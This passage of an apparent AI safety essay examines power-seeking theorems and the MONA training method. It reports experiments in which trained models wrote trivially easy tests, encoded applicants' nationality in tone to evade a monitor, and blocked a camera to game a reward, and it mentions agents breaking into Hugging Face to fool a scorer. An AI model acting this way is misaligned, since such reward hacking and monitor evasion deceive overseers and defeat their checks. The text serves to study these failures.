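The remaining effect works in the opposite direction, because a longer horizon can make a system account for harms that appear only later. Clickbait is optimal for a one-step recommender but stops being optimal when the system counts the trust it will lose. Similarly, a system advising someone on a job offer in another city may get the best rating today by telling them what they hope to hear. If it never counts later ratings, it has no incentive to mention drawbacks such as high rent.

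For advice, it also matters whether the person judges it before or after it has changed them. Carroll and colleagues note that if Bob judges the recommendations after they have changed him, manipulating him is optimal even with a horizon of one step. They compare this to the usual way of training language models on human preferences, where people read complete answers before choosing between them. A persuasive answer can change the reader's mind before the reader scores it, so training may reward flattery, an authoritative tone or the omission of awkward facts. If the minister's assistant were trained this way, it would need no extra time to influence its judge, because it could do so through the paragraph being judged.

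Judging by the person's original preferences doesn't reliably fix this. In another of their examples, a therapy chatbot learns what a user, Charlie, wants at the start and tries to satisfy those wants over many conversations. If Charlie initially approves of unhealthy thought patterns, the chatbot may keep encouraging them even though he would otherwise have come to question them.

### From possible goals to trained agents

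The resource calculation applies to an agent that pursues one given goal as well as it can. The counting theorems cover all possible goals, and critics have good reasons to doubt that we can learn much from them about the goals a trained agent will have.

Thorstad imagines that he values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the values would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. If blackmail and murder were added to his options, most permutations of his values would favour a crime. His chance of becoming a criminal would hardly change, because his upbringing and moral learning didn't assign values to actions at random. Thorstad argues that the same is true of an intelligent agent that learns from reasonably good training. Most permutations of its values might favour avoiding shutdown, but this doesn't show that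 training came close to producing any of them.

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) argues that if we assume almost nothing about how people choose a reward function, the theorems show at most that designers should choose it with some care. Someone who thinks that even careful designers will fail needs a separate argument for why the choice is difficult.

Turner and Tadepalli concede much of this. They say their results don't prove that people will build agents that seek power over the world, and that the results aren't concerning if the agent shares human interests. To connect the theorem with trained agents, they suggest, explicitly as speculation, that different reward functions would give agents different internal goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change that person's priorities.

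The speculation is partly plausible, because training with different rewards does produce different behaviour, but that doesn't make all permutations equally likely. Developers reward a coding agent for working code and never for a random arrangement of files, so the share of all possible goals that favour power is a poor estimate of the risk from that agent. Many of the tasks people actually set are easier with more resources, and the share of such tasks would be a more informative measure.

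Thorstad also objects that the theorems of Turner, Smith and colleagues concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, which are a long way from taking power from humanity. Gallow reaches similarly limited conclusions using decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence*. He finds that even an agent with random desires will be biased towards choices that leave less to chance and choices that preserve its desires. Thorstad's 2024 paper lists a third bias from Gallow's results, towards choices that keep options open.

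Random desires can produce a modest bias against chance. Suppose an agent can have one outcome for certain, a different outcome for certain, or a coin toss between two others, and each outcome's utility is a random number between 0 and 1. The coin toss is the best choice in 7/24 of cases, or about 29%, instead of a third, because the average of two random utilities is less likely to be very high than a single one. This bias does not imply that the agent would take power from anyone. Thorstad, drawing on Gallow, adds that disempowering people might even reduce the agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with.

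A short horizon weakens some of these biases more than others. If developers modify an agent only between sessions, an agent that cares only about the present session has no reason to stop them from changing its desires. It also has fewer future options to keep open. But it can still benefit from leaving less to chance, and the surest way may be to control the program that decides whether it has passed.

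The theorem about which actions are best also has a technical limit. As Thorstad states it, the theorem compares two actions that lead to separate regions, and it requires that the agent can't reach either region by starting with some third action. An agent that can wait a step before choosing doesn't meet this requirement, because waiting leaves both regions within reach. The ministry's agent can usually rent servers on Tuesday if it doesn't on Monday, so the theorem doesn't apply to its choice on Monday. The theorem fits decisions the agent can't put off, such as whether to resist an immediate shutdown.

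Thorstad also objects that the agent in the models is clever enough to defeat humanity but too simple to understand why it shouldn't. Turner replies that an agent can understand people's wishes and still not act on them. This reply matters most for tasks with a horizon above the threshold, where the agent has something to gain from power.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) concludes that there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. He agrees that the existing theorems depend on narrow assumptions, such as an agent that adds up discounted rewards or an environment with a particular structure. He therefore bases his own argument on finite decision trees and assumes only that the agent maximizes expected utility, however it ranks the final outcomes.

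But Tarsney also proves that options can't always be ranked by power. An agent choosing between twenty servers and a minister's trust, for example, might find that each makes possible some outcomes that the other doesn't. We couldn't predict its choice without knowing its goals. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. If one option gives the agent control over nearly everything that could happen, its goals matter much less to its choice.

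An agent with a short horizon seems unlikely to get that kind of power over the world. But if it cares only about its score in the next 20 minutes, it distinguishes outcomes only by their scores, and controlling the scorer would let it get any of them. We can then predict that it will want to control the scorer without knowing anything else about its task. This prediction assumes that training has produced an agent that cares about the score itself, and the theorems provide no evidence for that.

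## Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

An agent that cares only about its next reward has no use for servers that arrive tomorrow, but it also has no reason to read the image library's code before editing it. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, tries to keep the short horizon and still get work that needs planning. It reinforces each action only by the reward for that action, and part of that reward is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed it at Google DeepMind. (Sebastian Farquhar also led the work on path-specific objectives.)

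MONA targets reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want if they understood it. Developers usually change the reward when they notice the bad behaviour, but they can't do this for hacks they don't detect. MONA is for multi-step hacks that nobody can detect. Farquhar and colleagues call a hack "multi-step" if at least two of its steps are necessary for the high return and none of those steps is enough alone.

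### Moving the foresight into the reward

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest expected return, while a one-step agent counts only the reward for its present action. MONA also ignores later rewards, but adds an approval reward for taking action $a$ in state $s_i$:

$$r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a)$$

The first term, $r^I$, is the immediate reward from the task. The second, $r^A$, is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task.

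Suppose the library agent's first command is to read the code. Under ordinary training, this command gets credit if the tests pass 39 commands later. Under MONA, a reviewer might immediately give it 0.3 because reading the code usually helps. The update for that command is then the same whether or not the tests pass. The feedback horizon is one step, even though the reviewer considered all 40 steps when scoring.

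How good the agent can become depends on the approval, $r^A$. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if $r^A$ equals the future reward that the best possible policy would get, the MONA agent's policy is also the best possible. If $r^A$ equals the future reward that a human expert would get by taking over after the action, the agent does at least as well as the expert from every state. The agent picks the action that would be best if the expert took over afterward, and doing this at every step can only match or improve on the expert's own choices, so MONA can do better than imitating the expert.

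The safety argument is their Theorem 3.1. In a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, the agent has an incentive to control a variable if a path leads from its action through that variable to a reward it is maximizing. With ordinary training, each action affects the next state, which affects the one after, and every later state affects a reward that counts. The agent therefore has an incentive to control every state and reward until the end of the episode. With MONA, the only rewards that count are $r^I_i$ and $r^A_i$, so the agent has an incentive to control only those two rewards and the state its action immediately affects.

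For the finance ministry's agent, this means that using servers next week can't increase the reward for renting them today. But renting them earns approval if the overseer thinks they would help with the report. The agent's incentive to gain power then depends on whether the overseer wants it to have that power.

The agent in the theorem also still has an incentive to manipulate the overseer's present judgment. That agent maximizes exactly what training rewards, which a trained model may not do. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a "character" of its own might pursue reward hacks that its training doesn't encourage.

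### Easy tests and coded summaries

In the first experiment, a language model turns a request in plain English into ten test cases, then writes a program to pass them. Another model scores the tests for validity and correctness, but not for whether they cover difficult cases. The reward for the program depends on how many tests it passes, with a small penalty for length. The model can therefore cheat by writing tests that are correct but very easy.

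Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on this task ten times with ordinary reinforcement learning and ten times with MONA. They used identical rewards, but only ordinary training let the reward for the program reinforce the choice of tests. (They also told the model that it was a "bad programmer", because it was already so good at such problems that training would otherwise have had little to improve.)

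After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was cheating consistently. When a problem asked it to sort a list of numbers, it wrote ten identical tests that used the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and it wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Ordinary agents earned more training reward but did worse on high-quality tests that the researchers had held back.

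Because the rewards were identical, this is good evidence that passing credit backwards caused the cheating, but weaker evidence that MONA teaches an agent to write thorough tests. Nothing in MONA's reward favoured thoroughness either, so the better tests probably came from habits that Gemini already had and that MONA did not discourage.

The second experiment used invented loan applications from English and Welsh applicants. The agent first summarizes an application, then accepts or rejects it from the summary alone. A monitor penalizes any reference to nationality in the summary. The data are constructed so that nationality always predicts the correct decision, while the rule "accept if income exceeds expenses" is right 70% of the time. The reward is 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so an agent that uses only cash flow can average $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$.

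Across five runs, ordinary agents learned to convey nationality through tone, scoring above 0.4 while the monitor's penalty stayed below 0.002 out of 1. For example, one applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the application listed her as Welsh, the summary described her debt-to-income ratio as very low. When the researchers changed only her nationality to English, the summary said she had very little disposable income. Swapping nationalities greatly reduced the ordinary agents' scores. The five MONA agents scored about 0.4, and the swap made no difference to their scores.

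The monitor may not have taught the ordinary agents to hide what they were doing. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the agent still conveyed nationality through tone. The researchers think Gemini was disinclined to mention nationality even before this training, which made the coded version easier to learn.

They also tested whether the hack needed both steps by giving the agents' summaries to an untrained copy of the model. Early in training, the copy could exploit the ordinary agent's summaries nearly as well as the agent could, so the hack depended mostly on the summary. Later, the agent developed a code that it could read better than the copy could.

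Both experiments have only two steps, which is very little for a method meant to stop long plans. Another experiment, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, was inconclusive. The researchers expected ordinary training to produce collusion, with the agents taking turns to win at very low prices. The agents explored this, sometimes by hiding their price limits in their bids, but they settled on bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA.

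### The camera and the length of the horizon

The third experiment uses longer episodes in a much simpler world. An agent on a small grid, usually four squares by four, has to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera monitors the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in or after 50 steps. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each step. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can then push both boxes into the hole.

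An honest solution that takes 10 steps earns $1 - 0.10 = 0.90$. Blocking the camera might take 25 steps in all and earn $2 - 0.25 = 1.75$, so an agent that plans the whole episode blocks it. The MONA agent's approval is based on each position's value under a policy whose goal is to put only one box in the hole. A step towards the camera delays that box, so it earns less approval than a step towards the hole.

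Farquhar and colleagues then varied the feedback horizon, which they call the "optimization horizon", from one step to the full 50. With perfect approval, the one-step agent did what the designers intended, and agents with longer horizons were more likely to block the camera. When they added random noise to the approval, agents with short horizons often failed to get any box into the hole. Agents with longer horizons could solve the task, but when the horizon was too long, they blocked the camera again. Even with a lot of noise, some horizon in between gave good performance without hacking.

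An agent with very noisy approval was worse at avoiding the hack than an agent with no approval, though the agent with no approval needed a longer horizon to solve the task. The safe range of horizons also depended on how hard the hack was. When the boxes were translucent and the agent needed up to three of them to block the camera, it could have a longer horizon without cheating. A developer wouldn't usually know the length of the shortest hack in advance, and a more capable agent might find a shorter one.

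For horizons between one step and the whole episode, they propose an objective with an adjustable cutoff, $M$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i}^{i+M} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r^I(s_j, a_j)\right] + r^A(s_{i+M+1}, a_{i+M+1})$$

The agent counts its present reward and the next $M$ rewards, and the overseer's approval covers everything after that. (The grid experiment counts the present step too, so one-step MONA has a horizon of 1 there.)

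Rewards after the cutoff can still influence the agent indirectly. If $M = 2$, the agent at step 1 counts rewards up to step 3. But its action at step 3 depends on training that counted rewards up to step 5, so rewards at steps 4 and 5 can affect which action looks best at step 1. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be less dangerous than planning over the whole episode, but say the effects are hard to predict.

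They also cannot prove that shortening the horizon always reduces hacking, or that it always reduces reward. In one small example, a one-step agent happens to choose a path worth 91 in total, while a two-step agent chooses one worth −91. An agent could also take the first half of a hack because it looked good for other reasons, then finish the hack within its horizon. In a complicated setting, this seems much less likely than deliberate planning, but the possibility rules out a general guarantee.

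A neural network that always blocked the camera at the start of training unlearned this hack under MONA. This is the best evidence that MONA changes the agent's incentives and doesn't just keep it from discovering the hack.

### What the overseer may look at

A designer might want to improve the approval by checking it against results. Farquhar and colleagues tried this with the loans. After the agent wrote a summary, a fixed copy of the model made the loan decision, and they used the reward for that decision as the approval for the summary. The agent could no longer coordinate with its later self, but it learned to describe applicants in a tone that steered the copy towards the rewarded decision. The hack came back even though the agent still maximized only one step of reward.

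Approval therefore has to depend on whether an action seems good to the overseer, and not on what the action leads to. Between these extremes, Farquhar and colleagues describe a spectrum of methods, roughly from safest to least safe:

| How the overseer decides on approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves, and whether the action would help | Gives no credit for plans the overseer couldn't carry out |
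| Predicts how useful the action is if the agent continues, without seeing what it does next | Can reward an action that only looks useful |
| Delegates the prediction to a better forecaster, such as a research team or prediction market | The forecaster may foresee a hack succeeding and not mention that it is a hack |
| Finishes the task themselves, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the result | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack unknowingly |
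| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator and uses the result | Rewards any hack that works in the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish the task in reality and repeats the usual calculation | Is ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect the second method to be the right choice in many cases, because judging a plan is easier than producing one. The third is more dangerous than it looks. In a prediction market on loan decisions, for example, traders might notice the coded nationality and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why the price had risen.

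For the land tax, an official would judge each step of the analysis under the first two methods. Under the fourth, the official would finish the report from the agent's draft, and the agent could learn to word the draft to lead the official to a particular conclusion.

People can't rate every step of a large training run, so developers would probably use a model to predict their approval. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested this in the grid world. One simple classifier estimated the chance that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, another estimated the chance that it belonged to the hack, and the approval was the first estimate minus the second. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time. In the data Google DeepMind released, MONA with exact approval led to the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time, while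 ordinary training led to hacking 91.5% of the time.

Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. The run also had only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. Longer training might have produced a competent, honest agent or brought back the hack, so it is still unclear whether learned approval is safe.

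### Rewarding a forecast of profit

In Carlsmith's example, a company rewards a model today for decisions that look good for long-term profit. This is approval reward under another name, and it raises the question of whether approval brings back the long horizon that the training removed.

The feedback horizon stays short because next year's accounts are never used in a training update. The objective horizon may still become long if the model comes to care about the profit itself and not just about impressing its managers. Better approval could make this more likely by removing easier ways to earn the reward. Carlsmith wonders whether the long-term goal would then count as the one the company specified rather than an accident of training, though he doesn't think the label matters much.

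Such a model would have many uses for money, computers and political influence. MONA wouldn't reinforce a scheme to acquire them if the managers saw no value in it, even if the scheme would have worked. This is an advantage over training on actual profits, which would reinforce whatever succeeded. But a model that had come to care about profit for its own sake could keep earning approval until it was released, then try the scheme.

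The managers might also approve of gaining power. If they think the company should buy up its suppliers, a model that optimizes only for today's approval will recommend it. Approval limits the pursuit of power to what the overseer understands and accepts, but this limit helps only if the overseer's own aims are acceptable.

### Ngo's objections and Shah's replies

Farquhar and colleagues cite an earlier critic of this approach, the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who argued in 2020 that myopic training made supervision much harder for no clear gain in safety. Rohin Shah, later the senior author of the MONA paper, replied at length.

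Ngo's first objection was that approving single actions makes more work for the overseer. An ordinary trainer only has to recognize a good outcome, while this overseer has to know in advance which actions will lead to one. For example, when an agent sends an email, an ordinary trainer can wait for the reply before judging the email. Ngo thought that having to judge every move of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, would have delayed its development by years or decades.

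Shah agreed that this was a significant handicap wherever people can specify the reward correctly, as they can in Go. But nobody can wait a century to give feedback on a long task, so someone has to predict the results. He preferred that the overseer make the prediction, because we can't trust the agent to choose what we would think is good. He added that the overseer could watch a whole sequence of actions before deciding how much to approve of each.

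Ngo replied that this would give up the benefit. If several actions together fool the overseer into thinking the final state is excellent, the overseer will approve of them all, and training will reinforce the whole manipulative plan. The loan experiment with the fixed copy supports his argument, since the hack returned once approval depended on results. MONA therefore rules out approval based on outcomes, so it has the full handicap.

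His second objection was mathematical. Let $M(s,a)$ now stand for the approval of action $a$ in state $s$. An ordinary, far-sighted agent will rank its actions in exactly the same way if its reward is

$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is an action available there. Suppose every state offers one action with an approval of 1 and another with 0, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The converted rewards are 0.1 and −0.9. Taking the approved action forever is worth $0.1/(1-0.9) = 1$, and taking the other action once before returning to the approved one is worth $-0.9 + 0.9 = 0$. These match the original approvals, so Ngo saw no reason to expect myopic training to produce safer thinking.

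Shah accepted the conversion but thought it pointless, because it makes the agent work out again which actions deserve credit after the overseer has decided. His main argument was that small errors in a reward function can give an agent reason to cause a catastrophe, whereas small errors in approval probably won't.

The equivalence is correct, but it doesn't make the two kinds of training equally tolerant of mistakes. Suppose that, in the example, the overseer mistakenly gives an approval of 10 to an action in one remote state. A one-step agent will take that action if it happens to be there, but it has no reason to go there. The conversion preserves this behavior by lowering the far-sighted agent's reward for entering the state. That reward is $1 - 0.9 \times 10 = -8$, so the total value of entering is $-8 + 0.9 \times 10 = 1$, the same as any other approved action. A designer who wrote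 a reward function directly and made the same mistake wouldn't include this reduction, so a far-sighted agent would plan a route to the state.

Turner added in the discussion that the equivalence proves too much. Every policy, even a random one, is optimal for some reward function, but nobody would infer from this that a random policy seeks power.

Ngo conceded that the equivalence fails if an agent can tamper with its training. An agent that can raise its later rewards has a reason to do so under ordinary training but not under myopic training. He doubted that this mattered much, because an agent is unlikely to break into its own training system by chance, and one that does so on purpose already has the intentions we wanted to prevent. The camera agent and the loan agents did find their hacks by trial and error, but those hacks were easy to reach, so Ngo could still be right about a well-protected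 training system.

Ngo's hardest case for approval is an agent that writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time and plans to include propaganda in favour of AI. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book, including the propaganda, and may be influenced by that prediction. Predicting less precisely might avoid this, but the overseer then couldn't supervise detailed work. For example, someone training an agent to build a rocket has to know months ahead which bolts the rocket will need. Ngo concluded that an overseer good enough to train a competitive agent would effectively be judging long-term consequences anyway.

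Shah answered with two simpler cases. In the first, an agent trained to win a boat race had learned to drive in circles collecting points, and he thought a person approving each action would have stopped it. In the second, an overseer who wants an agent to collect berries will disapprove when it starts taking over the world to get more. Ngo replied that a person who noticed the same behaviour could also penalize it through an ordinary reward. Turner doubted that many separate approvals of particular actions would happen to form a dangerous plan.

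They agreed that they mainly disagreed about whether people can approve of an action without estimating its consequences. Shah thought people can, since they mostly act on habits and rules. For example, most of us reject killing one person to give five others organ transplants, and we don't add up the outcomes first. He accepted that an overseer less intelligent than the agent would probably have to focus on consequences, but hoped that help from other AI systems would keep the overseer ahead of the agent.

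Both also thought myopic training alone is unlikely to produce short-sighted thinking, so the exchange doesn't support using MONA to shorten the objective horizon. The later experiments favour Shah on the narrower question of what training reinforces. In the test-writing task, the overseer knew no more under MONA than under ordinary training and never noticed the easy tests, yet only ordinary training reinforced them. The experiments don't answer the objection about the novel, because judging whether a short test is correct takes very little foresight.

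### How large a step may be

MONA does not prevent hacks that fit within one step. In the test-writing experiment, the agent could have written a program that recognized each test and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. A chatbot can likewise flatter the user in a single reply. Farquhar and colleagues think such hacks are usually easier to detect than multi-step ones, and they recommend combining MONA with other ways of improving the overseer's judgment.

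MONA's protection therefore depends heavily on what counts as a step. If the whole library patch is one step, MONA does nothing to stop the agent from planning a hack across all 40 commands. If each command is a step, the reviewer must make 40 judgments, and a command that looks pointless alone may be essential to the repair. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately, and safely smaller than the agent would need to do unacceptable harm. Steps might have to be very short for a highly capable agent, but nobody knows how short they would need to be.

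Dividing a task into smaller steps doesn't help when a single step can do the harm. One edit can put a security hole in the image library, and one paragraph can persuade the minister to adopt a bad tax. If the paragraph is the adviser's only output, training on ratings of that paragraph is already short-sighted, so MONA adds nothing. MONA could make a difference in a long conversation about whether to take a job in another city. Ordinary training might reinforce an early reply because it made the person more dependent and so led them to give higher ratings later, while MONA would reward that reply only for how useful it seemed at the time.

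Limiting an agent to plans its overseer can appreciate also rules out some excellent plans. Move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against the champion Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players at first, but it turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have had great difficulty learning that move, because an overseer would have had no reason to approve of it. This is clearly a loss in Go, because the reward is exactly right. When the reward may be wrong, a baffling action could be a discovery or a reward hack, and people can't always tell which.

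Because of this drawback, they recommended in January 2025 that developers rely on monitoring for the time being and keep MONA for later systems, or for cases where even rare disguised failures would be unacceptable. Their example was an agent that learns to make money by sending ransomware. A scanner might catch the ransomware at first, but ordinary training against the scanner could teach the agent to compress the malicious code to evade detection. MONA wouldn't reinforce the compression unless compressed code looked more useful to the overseer.

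Their recommendation assumed that people could still detect and correct reward hacking before it did serious damage. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to find out how to fool a scorer, which gives some reason to doubt that assumption. MONA might not have stopped them, though, because the break-in happened during an evaluation, when a training method can help only through the habits the agents have already learned.

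## Whether useful work requires aiming at distant outcomes

MONA's short horizon comes at the price of some brilliant plans. A more general argument holds that every bound strong enough to remove the incentive to gain power has a far higher price, because the incentive comes from the same property that makes an agent useful. One can assemble the argument from remarks by Turner and Tadepalli:

1. People can direct a generally useful system at many different outcomes.
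2. Such a system is therefore retargetable over outcomes, and not just over its immediate actions.
3. If most outcomes require power, a system that is retargetable over outcomes tends to seek power.
4. A bound that removes this tendency must therefore remove general usefulness too.

Turner and Tadepalli support the link between usefulness and retargetability by pointing out that a good training algorithm isn't restricted to one task, such as cleaning rooms. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, for example, if the only reward is 1 for being in the starting position, any reasonable algorithm trains an agent to stay put. If we swap that reward with the one for the end of the game, an algorithm that explores well enough would train an agent to beat the whole game. They speculate that algorithms often impress us because we can redirect them in this way.

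The rest of the argument depends on their remark that retargetability over actions is less worrying but also less useful, which they don't defend at length. The conclusion about bounds is an unproven inference from that remark.

### What counts as an outcome

The remark is convincing for Montezuma's Revenge, where an action is one of five moves and choosing a move for its own sake achieves very little. It is much less convincing when a single action can be a whole document. If the minister's assistant writes its paragraph on the land tax as a single action, it chooses among an enormous number of possible paragraphs. Being able to redirect it from one to another is very useful, even though the assistant chooses only its present action.

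Much valuable work doesn't require the agent to aim at anything that happens after delivery. People can judge a proof, a translation or a patch for the image library as a finished product.

The theorem also has conditions that such work may not meet. The system must be able to accept the permuted goals that the theorem counts. If developers only reward finished patches, a goal that ranks owning a data centre next year highest isn't among the possible targets. Most of the outcomes must also require power. Suppose people ask an agent for 1,000 kinds of product, and it can make 950 of them with the tools it already has. Then most of its possible targets require nothing more.

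But an agent can benefit from power it doesn't need. The library agent can write any patch without extra servers, but more computing time might help it find the right one. Judging a finished product can therefore remove the agent's incentive to gain power after delivery, but not while it is working.

The argument's step from the training process to the agent also needs more support. In Turner and Tadepalli's account, the process is retargetable and the agent it produces seeks power. A company could use one retargetable process to train a separate agent for each job, and nobody would need to retarget the agents themselves. This objection is weaker for language models, because a user can retarget a finished model by writing a new prompt.

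### Human executives with AI advisers

Work on finished products would still be a poor substitute if systems with distant goals outcompeted everyone who relied on it. Barak and Edelman (2022) argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that such systems wouldn't. They call a goal long-term if it needs planning on the scale of taking over the world, in time, complexity and the number of people involved. Designing a bridge, winning at chess and choosing shares for the best return next week are short-term goals by this definition. These goals are outcomes, not just immediate actions, so the systems Barak and Edelman have in mind are retargetable over outcomes, but only nearby ones.

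They accept for the sake of argument that someone will build a powerful system with long-term goals. They argue that people would lose control only if such systems also dominated several key fields, because the systems would be competing with people assisted by AI with short-term goals. They imagine two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. An AI adviser might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the executive could follow the reasoning and check the result. An AI chief executive's strategy might be impossible for anyone to summarize, like a queen sacrifice in chess that works only because of a vast tree of possible replies, and the board would have to trust it blindly.

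Barak and Edelman expect the first firm to keep up because the distant future is hard to predict. A sophisticated weather model easily beats a simple one over a few days, but its advantage shrinks in longer forecasts. They think extra intelligence has similarly diminishing returns in long-term strategy. As evidence, they cite scores from the Swedish army's entrance exams. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, while heads of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 above, although the executives earned three times as much.

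They also argue that training over long horizons is inefficient. Suppose an agent gets a reward only at the end, and each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end. It reaches the reward in about 37% of attempts when the task has 100 steps and about 0.004% when it has 1,000.

They think short training shouldn't teach a system to sacrifice one task for the next. For example, a deployed coding system that writes the tests for its own future work could plant a faulty test, accepting a low score now to get easy marks later. They consider this worry unfounded because the system's training rewarded each task separately. The test-writing experiment with MONA supports them on this point, since the agents learned to write easy tests only when training passed the later reward back to the earlier step. Their argument therefore depends on training not crediting a task with rewards earned after it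 ends.

### Replies to the case for short-term systems

In the discussion of *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* on the Alignment Forum, Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, objected to the appeal to chaos. The relevant mathematics covers systems that settle into a stable long-run pattern, whatever their starting state. Economic output and technology have kept growing without settling, which leaves room for a better planner to gain an advantage. Her objection seems right, and it applies to gaining power, because an agent can know that money will be useful in ten years even if it can't predict an election that far away.

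Another commenter notes that a system with a distant goal could pursue it through simple steps it is good at, such as breaking into computers. If so, a system with long-term goals could be dangerous even if Barak and Edelman are right that elaborate long-term plans rarely work.

The Swedish scores are the weakest part of their case. An examination measures only some of the abilities an executive needs, and companies don't always choose the best candidate. One commenter also cites a study of the same data in which executives with higher scores tended to run larger companies and earn more, though the effect wasn't very large.

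Comparing AI systems with human engineers is difficult because human engineers don't have only short-term goals. An engineer's bridge design is a short-term product, but the engineer also wants a career, a good reputation and a happy life. A reader of Barak's blog adds that science depends on long-term programmes. Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes, but it wasn't obvious that his approach would work until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. Reviewers could judge each paper, but someone had to decide that the unfinished approach was worth years of effort.

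A more worrying reply concerns how a company would supervise short-term systems. It could judge their code by reading it, or run the code and see what users report in the first hour. The company learns more by running it, so competition favours that method, but it also rewards software that hides its faults or fakes the reports. If the company discovers some of this months later and trains against it, the systems might learn not to tamper, or they might learn only to avoid tampering that people will ever discover. The second lesson would give them a long-term goal that nobody wanted, much as Carlsmith fears from correcting old rewards. The commenter who raised this made a "wild guess" of 40% that such tampering would become a significant problem under the methods of the time.

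Edelman answered that companies would take tampering as seriously as shoddy accounting because it would hurt them too, but that some would still slip through and cause alarm. Another commenter compared the situation to the overuse of antibiotics, where everyone has a reason to make the immediate problem go away. Each may be right about a different kind of fault. A company will notice when its customers leave, but it has less reason to look for a security hole that harms only strangers.

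### Building long projects from short tasks

If people supply the long-term direction, they could assemble a large project from many short tasks. Eric Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* develops this idea as "comprehensive AI services", a collection of systems that each deliver a bounded result using bounded resources in a bounded time. Some of them would develop new services, so the collection could become as capable as a general agent without any one system pursuing an overall goal. For the land tax, one service might forecast rents, another draft versions of the law and a third look for errors, while officials choose among the drafts.

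On this view, people can redirect the collection toward different distant outcomes even though each part works only on its own task. This works only if difficult thinking can be divided into tasks that someone can do without knowing the rest.

The research organization Ought tested this on people in late 2018, as Goldhaber and Evans describe in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*. They used problems from Project Euler, a website whose puzzles need mathematical insight and a working program. A player working alone would typically have needed 20 to 90 minutes to solve a problem. In the relay, each player worked for ten minutes, then passed a shared document and the code to someone who hadn't seen the problem. The relay ended when a player found the right answer, which the website could verify.

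The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. The longest relay had 41 players and failed, probably because of one wrong line of code that no player found in ten minutes. Some players opened a ten-page document and spent their whole turn reading it. One participant recalled making the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

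This isn't strong evidence that short tasks can't add up to long ones. The players did 48 hours of work, an average of 72 minutes per problem, and 15 of the problems had five players or fewer. The players were also inexperienced, and Goldhaber and Evans didn't rigorously compare them with people working alone. Unlike the players, an AI system can read ten pages in seconds, but it might still miss the faulty line.

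Better preparation can help a lot. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Microtasking on Programming*, Aghayi and LaToza assigned 28 developers to build part of an online shop in four-hour sessions. Half worked alone in the usual way. The others worked in teams of seven on "microtasks", each limited to a single function and described in enough detail that the developer needed no other information. The teams got 5.76 times as much done as a lone developer, and code quality didn't differ significantly. Each team member was less productive than a lone developer by a factor of 1.3, but made a first contribution after 44 minutes instead of 164.

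These results are encouraging for Drexler's idea, but Aghayi and LaToza didn't study the effort of designing the program so that it could be split up, or the maintenance of existing code. The image library needs maintenance, and a fault there may involve several functions at once.

Errors also accumulate. EleutherAI, a research group, had GPT-3, a language model from 2020, solve nested arithmetic problems either directly or one step at a time. Working in steps was much better at every depth, but its accuracy fell from 66% with one level of nesting to 39% with two and 17% with three. (Direct answers fell from 15% to 2%.) If a project needs $n$ independent tasks and each is right with probability $p$, the chance that all of them are right is

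$$p^n$$

With 50 tasks and $p = 0.98$, the chance that every task is correct is about 36%. If a reviewer finds and corrects nine out of ten errors, it rises to about 90%. Short tasks can therefore make a long project reliable if people can check each piece, which is often easier than producing it. The formula doesn't cover mistakes in the plan, because the project could be the wrong one even if every piece is correct.

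### How a long horizon can return

Even if every task is short, the whole system can behave like an agent with a distant goal, for example through shared memory. The relay players had only ten minutes each, but they passed a plan from one to the next in their notes. If an agent writes "keep the server access we got yesterday" in a project's notes, later agents may follow the instruction without wanting lasting access themselves. People could limit this by letting agents pass on only the code and its tests, but the relay suggests that the next worker would then lose time rediscovering what to do.

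Another way is to reward every agent for the success of the whole project. Suppose 300 agents each spend 15 minutes on a new version of the image library, and training reinforces all their actions if it sells well six months later. The incentivized episode is then at least six months, however short the sessions are. An early agent that quietly obtained extra servers would get credit for any help those servers gave the other 299 agents. Rewarding each agent only for its own piece of the work avoids this, although the company may still keep the team of agents whose products sell best.

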